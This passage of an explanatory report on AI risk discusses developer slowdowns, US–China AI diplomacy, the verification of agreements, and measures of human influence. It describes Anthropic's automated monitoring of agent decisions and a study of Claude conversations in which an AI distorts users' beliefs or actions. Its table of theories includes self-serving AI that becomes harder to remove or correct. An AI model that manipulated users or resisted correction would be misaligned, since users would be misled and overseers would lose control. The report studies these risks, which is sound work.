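Developers might also raise their standards one at a time, with no agreement and no new law. The economist Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for work on how rules shape incentives, argues in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that higher safety standards could be encouraged even without formal government regulation. He adds that the leading nations need caution most, because all current predictions about AI are speculative and the countries that adopt it first have no earlier example to learn from. People who warn about China usually argue the opposite, that the leader in particular must not slow down.

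Amodei describes one way to raise standards in this way. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race as well. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so getting everyone to meet them would be too small a gain to make up for the added racing. He adds that a company in second place could set the same example.

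Recruits and customers can reward a company only for what they can see. They can find out whether it admits inspectors, but not whether it cut a test short. Amodei compares the inspectors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

Myerson's essay also describes a danger that would remain even if models were perfectly safe and obedient. He expects AI to replace many of the people who process information for large organisations, leaving fewer people in charge of bigger organisations. In the twentieth century, technology expanded the literate middle class that does this work, which he thinks may have helped democracy to spread. A slowdown would give societies more time to respond to the loss of these jobs.

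### Washington and Beijing

Whether China must be part of a slowdown depends on how long it needs to last. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. By his figures, American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so most of that time would have to come from a deal with China or from measures that hold China back, such as chip controls. Lifland expects the slowdown to need many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

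Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House that month, both sides announced further talks by November and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

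In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next US-China meeting, in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this speech, but also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the eve of the meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

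None of these announced terms limits what either country may build. Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Requiring tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison holds only if a small lead in AI, like a few extra missiles, would not be decisive.

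### Counting missiles and inspecting models

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, June 2026) examines how those treaties came about, starting from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that even enemies can prefer some of the same outcomes. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States led in nuclear weapons and tried to lock in its lead. Once most of that lead was gone, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept looking for an edge through larger weapons, more warheads per missile and better defences. This made deterrence less stable, and they began to negotiate limits. If AI follows the same course, the United States may not accept real limits until it stops believing it can stay ahead.

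The nuclear treaties also relied on things that inspectors could measure. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a device that told the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is digital, is developed mainly by private companies, and may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even a treaty that both sides can verify may not last, as when New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

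The paper therefore suggests that it may be too early for binding limits, and that countries could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of caps. The US–China warning channel is one example. The paper calls for AI researchers to lead in developing ways to verify stronger agreements. It also describes a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI. But a state has to find a secret project before it can sabotage it, so this plan also depends on knowing what the rival is doing.

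Anthropic's delay shows how hard a slowdown would be to verify from outside. The company's research continued, so its chips may have stayed just as busy, and satellite images of its data centres or readings of their power use might not have revealed the delay. An inspector would need to see which jobs were running to confirm that pretraining had not begun. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could check this, but so far no government has agreed to let a rival country's inspectors make such checks.

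### Signs that a slowdown is holding

The clearest early sign that developers can slow down together would be a leading developer postponing a training run after another has done so, for a similar time and without an incident of its own to explain the delay. Announcements are weak evidence, because a company can describe an ordinary slip in its schedule as caution. Researchers should compare the time between a developer's models with its past intervals, especially after a rival releases a better model, when continuing to wait means giving up something of value.

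If limits were being verified, evaluators would report that a run had not started or that a company had broken a commitment, and they would publish this even when the company objected. A company that broke a commitment would then lose something, such as a contract or permission to continue. If evaluators published only favorable reports for a year, either the developers had kept every commitment or the evaluators weren't free to report failures. Between governments, one country would warn the other about a failure of its own model, and the two would then decide together what to test or stop.

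Anthropic's next run will be an early test of whether a developer will delay despite competition. The company has said that it will wait beyond January if its security and alignment aren't ready. If it starts before they are ready because a rival has pulled ahead, it will have let competition decide the timing.

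## Is human influence already falling?

People could lose influence to AI whether developers hurry or wait. Separating three measurements helps show whether this has begun. At the bank that lets software approve its mortgages, one could measure how much of the lending work the software does, who decides on each loan, or whether directors, customers and lawmakers can still change how the bank lends. Only the last measures human influence, which people could have or lack whether software did all of a bank's work or none of it.

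### How much work AI does

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). This figure measures work rather than influence, and it doesn't show that people write less code than before. According to the same filing, the daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If people still wrote a tenth of that, they would be writing over four times as much code per engineer as the company produced in 2024. Much of the extra code may also be worth little. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offers a guess that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

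Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff did each one, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. None of the work reached the top level, full autonomy, but over 90 per cent was at least a collaboration between people and AI. An index like this can jump when many tasks move from "collaborated" to "led" at about the same time, even if each has changed only a little.

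AI's effect on jobs is harder to see outside the AI companies. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

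The layoff count could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Nearly half of the 16 per cent decline had happened by June 2023, and Frank's team thinks higher interest rates and cuts at big technology firms are more likely causes than AI. That still leaves more than half of the decline to explain. The layoff count could also be too low, because it leaves out people whom companies never hire. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

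### Labour's share of income

Employment can remain steady while workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share of income to fall gradually towards zero as AI replaces workers, while growth hides the change. In the United States, the share has reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The same measure, which covers non-farm businesses, was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

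Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of American income went to workers. This measure has a different denominator from the one that gave 52.8 per cent, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a fall.

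AI cannot have started this decline. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that labour's share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). At the average pace since 2001, the share would take more than a century to reach zero. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction therefore requires a much faster fall, and a few record lows don't yet show that one is under way.

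Labour's share of total income measures one source of influence, what people earn from work. It can fall while workers get richer. If pay grows by 3 per cent in a year and total income by 5 per cent, a share of 50 per cent drops to about 49 per cent. Whether workers could win a strike that year would depend on whether their employers could replace them, however high or low the share was.

### Who decides

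Anthropic also publishes figures on how it oversees its AI agents. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. Anthropic therefore leaves nearly all individual decisions to agents and monitors, but this doesn't show that its managers have lost control of the company. They recently postponed a training run, for example.

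AI systems are also getting better at choosing what to do. In one of Anthropic's internal experiments, Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The experiment measured Claude's ability to make these choices, but it doesn't show whether companies let AI make them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* suggests a way to find out, by sorting records of AI use into tasks such as writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run next. If AI's share of tasks like deciding on the next experiment rose, researchers would be giving up decisions as well as work.

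In other industries, the best evidence on people's changing roles comes from interviews. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. Where these companies used generative AI, workers did less of a task themselves and spent more time supervising it. For instance, some customer service staff now monitor customers' conversations with a bot. The study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require.

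People who supervise AI systems could end up deciding more or less than they did before. Armstrong and Shah compare the well-paid operators of nuclear plants, who must understand a complex system, with machine operators who watch automated equipment for low pay. A lawyer who now approves an AI system's contracts instead of drafting them might end up in either position. The study did not measure how often supervisors overruled the AI, which would help show which position they were in.

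Armstrong and Shah stress that companies used AI in very different ways, and conclude that employers can choose what it does to jobs. However, the companies were at an early stage, and a Google grant partly funded the research. Variation is also one of the conditions for competitive selection, and it may not last if the companies that keep skilled supervisors do worse than the rest. The entrepreneurship teacher Paul Cheek already argues that companies fall behind by keeping people in decisions that AI can make more efficiently, according to MIT Sloan's *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*.

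### What 1.5 million conversations show

People also hand over decisions in private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. The paper defines "disempowerment" more narrowly than this reference does. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

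One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure them into ranking the economy above nature, against their own values. Or the person might value the forest but be too busy to write a public comment, ask the AI to write it, and submit something that misstates their position.

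A person's values are seldom clear from a chat transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these distortions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case of the first kind would be an AI system confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

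| What the raters looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user made a value judgment that wasn't their own | None found |

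The signs in the lower rows include users sending messages that Claude had written and later telling it, "it wasn't me". Such cases are probably undercounted, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

The rates of severe cases are less precise than they look. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that measure counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a "moderate" one. If 1 per cent of all conversations were moderate and the model rated one in twenty of them as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

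Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, partly because different kinds of people may have started giving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters for competition because a company that trains its models on such ratings, as OpenAI did before its flattering update, would select for the problem.

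The study measures who forms a person's judgments and takes their actions, so it belongs with the figures on decisions. Sharma and colleagues say that someone can see clearly and act on their own values even when the world doesn't turn out as they want. The person in their example might write a sincere comment about the forest that the council never reads.

### Does public opinion change anything?

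In a poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties said too fast. If people have influence over AI, one might expect governments and companies to respond.

Some did act in the two months that followed. OpenAI let in outside evaluators, Anthropic put off a training run, and a California senator introduced a bill to limit research on advanced AI. The federal government moved the other way. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

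This record is weak evidence for or against influence. The companies had their own reasons to act, such as protecting their models from theft, and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators when the poll came out. Two months is also too short to pass most laws. The poll doesn't show what people wanted done about AI or how much they cared, and voters who dislike the pace may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

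Above all, there is no baseline against which to measure a fall in human influence. For years, large majorities of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers and Congress failed to require them, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. To detect a change, researchers would have to follow many issues over a long period. Suppose governments once adopted 40 of every 100 policies that a majority wanted, and now adopt 30. With 100 issues in each period, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if nothing had changed. With 400 in each, it would very rarely arise by chance, but AI would still be only one of several possible causes.

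### What an index of influence would need

Kulveit and colleagues list measures that researchers could track. Sorting them by what they measure shows how few concern influence itself.

| Proposed measure | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP, with AI's share as a separate category | Work |
| Share of popular books, videos and other content that people made | Work |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make | Decisions |
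| Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | Decisions |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Work and decisions |
| Complexity of new laws | Whether people can understand what they might want to change |
| How well traditional democratic mechanisms still work | Influence |

The last of these is also the hardest to measure. Researchers could start with people's attempts to change something, such as strikes, ballot measures, shareholder resolutions and appeals against automated decisions, and record whether each change happened, how long it took and how much it cost. This is the same test as ordering a company to pay a dividend and seeing whether it does, applied to a whole society.

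A success rate alone would mislead. If workers win 40 of 100 strikes in one decade and 12 of 20 in the next, their success rate has risen from 40 to 60 per cent, but they may have given up on all but the easiest strikes. The index should therefore also count attempts and include a survey of which changes people wanted but didn't try for. People should answer the survey before they consult an AI system, in case the system changes what they want.

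Anyone designing an index must also decide whose influence it measures. If a thousand shareholders gain as much influence as a million workers lose, an average over everyone could stay flat while power became concentrated. Separate figures for people with and without capital would reveal this. They would also help distinguish a loss of influence by most people from a loss by everyone, a distinction that matters to nearly every dispute in this field.

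Someone independent must collect data on the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Outside checks also have limits. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, it estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but said that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Globaia, which summarises the assessment, adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

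### Finding the thresholds

Kulveit and colleagues ask researchers to find the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. In principle, researchers could look for one by measuring feedback between the economy, the state and culture, where a loss of human influence in one causes further losses in the others. If each loss causes another half as large, a ratio of 0.5, then an initial loss of 10 points on some scale of influence grows to a total of 20. If a later loss of 10 grows to 50, the ratio has risen to 0.8. That rise would be a warning while there was still time to act, because at a ratio of 1 the losses would never level off. Nobody has a good enough scale for this yet, and large shocks are too rare to allow many measurements.

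Single organisations are easier to study. A hospital might be able to run safely for two days without its AI systems but need six months to hire and train the staff to replace them. Its managers could still threaten to switch the systems off, but they couldn't carry out the threat. The hospital passed a threshold when replacing the systems began to take longer than it could manage without them. Regulators could measure both times with drills, much as they already require banks to show that they could survive a crisis. Averages would hide the danger here too, since a country's electricity grid might be unable to cope even if all its hospitals could.

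### What each view predicts

Nearly everyone in this debate expects AI to do more work and make more decisions. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes a forecast that by 2029 AI will complete most of the tasks studied to a barely sufficient standard 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Greenblatt and Kulveit could both accept this forecast, along with a further fall in labour's share of income. Their views differ on what happens when people try to change something.

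| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition displaces humans even when AI systems obey (Kulveit, Critch) | Attempts at change fail more often and take longer, eventually even for owners and officials | Heavily automated companies and agencies change course as readily as before |
| Owners keep control if AI systems serve them (Greenblatt, Davidson) | Owners still get what they order, while people without capital may lose influence | Owners with loyal AI systems give orders that have less and less effect |
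| Markets breed self-serving AI (Hendrycks) | Each generation of AI systems is harder to remove or correct | Removal gets no harder as competition increases |
| AI is domesticated (Boudry, Friederich) | Developers and regulators keep removing bad traits once they notice them | Known faults persist because removing them costs too much business |
| People resist (Jedlička) | Strikes, bans and political movements grow as the harm grows | People lose more and protest less |

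These predictions may be hard to tell apart over the next few years. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, so a steady index in 2030 would not refute their prediction. Greenblatt's argument is about a future in which AI does nearly everything. Across the economy, any effect of AI on influence will also be hard to separate from the effects of elections, recessions and wars.

The differences should appear sooner where automation has gone furthest, such as in software companies and AI developers. Researchers could measure each year how long such a company takes to carry out an order from its board, a court or a regulator as AI takes over more of the work. They would need to compare orders of similar difficulty, because a more productive company can also make easy changes faster. If companies still carried out board orders within weeks but took longer every year to carry out court orders,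 Davidson's worry about concentrated power would look better founded than Kulveit's worry that everyone loses influence. If board orders also took longer while the AI systems still followed their instructions, Greenblatt would have to explain the delay.
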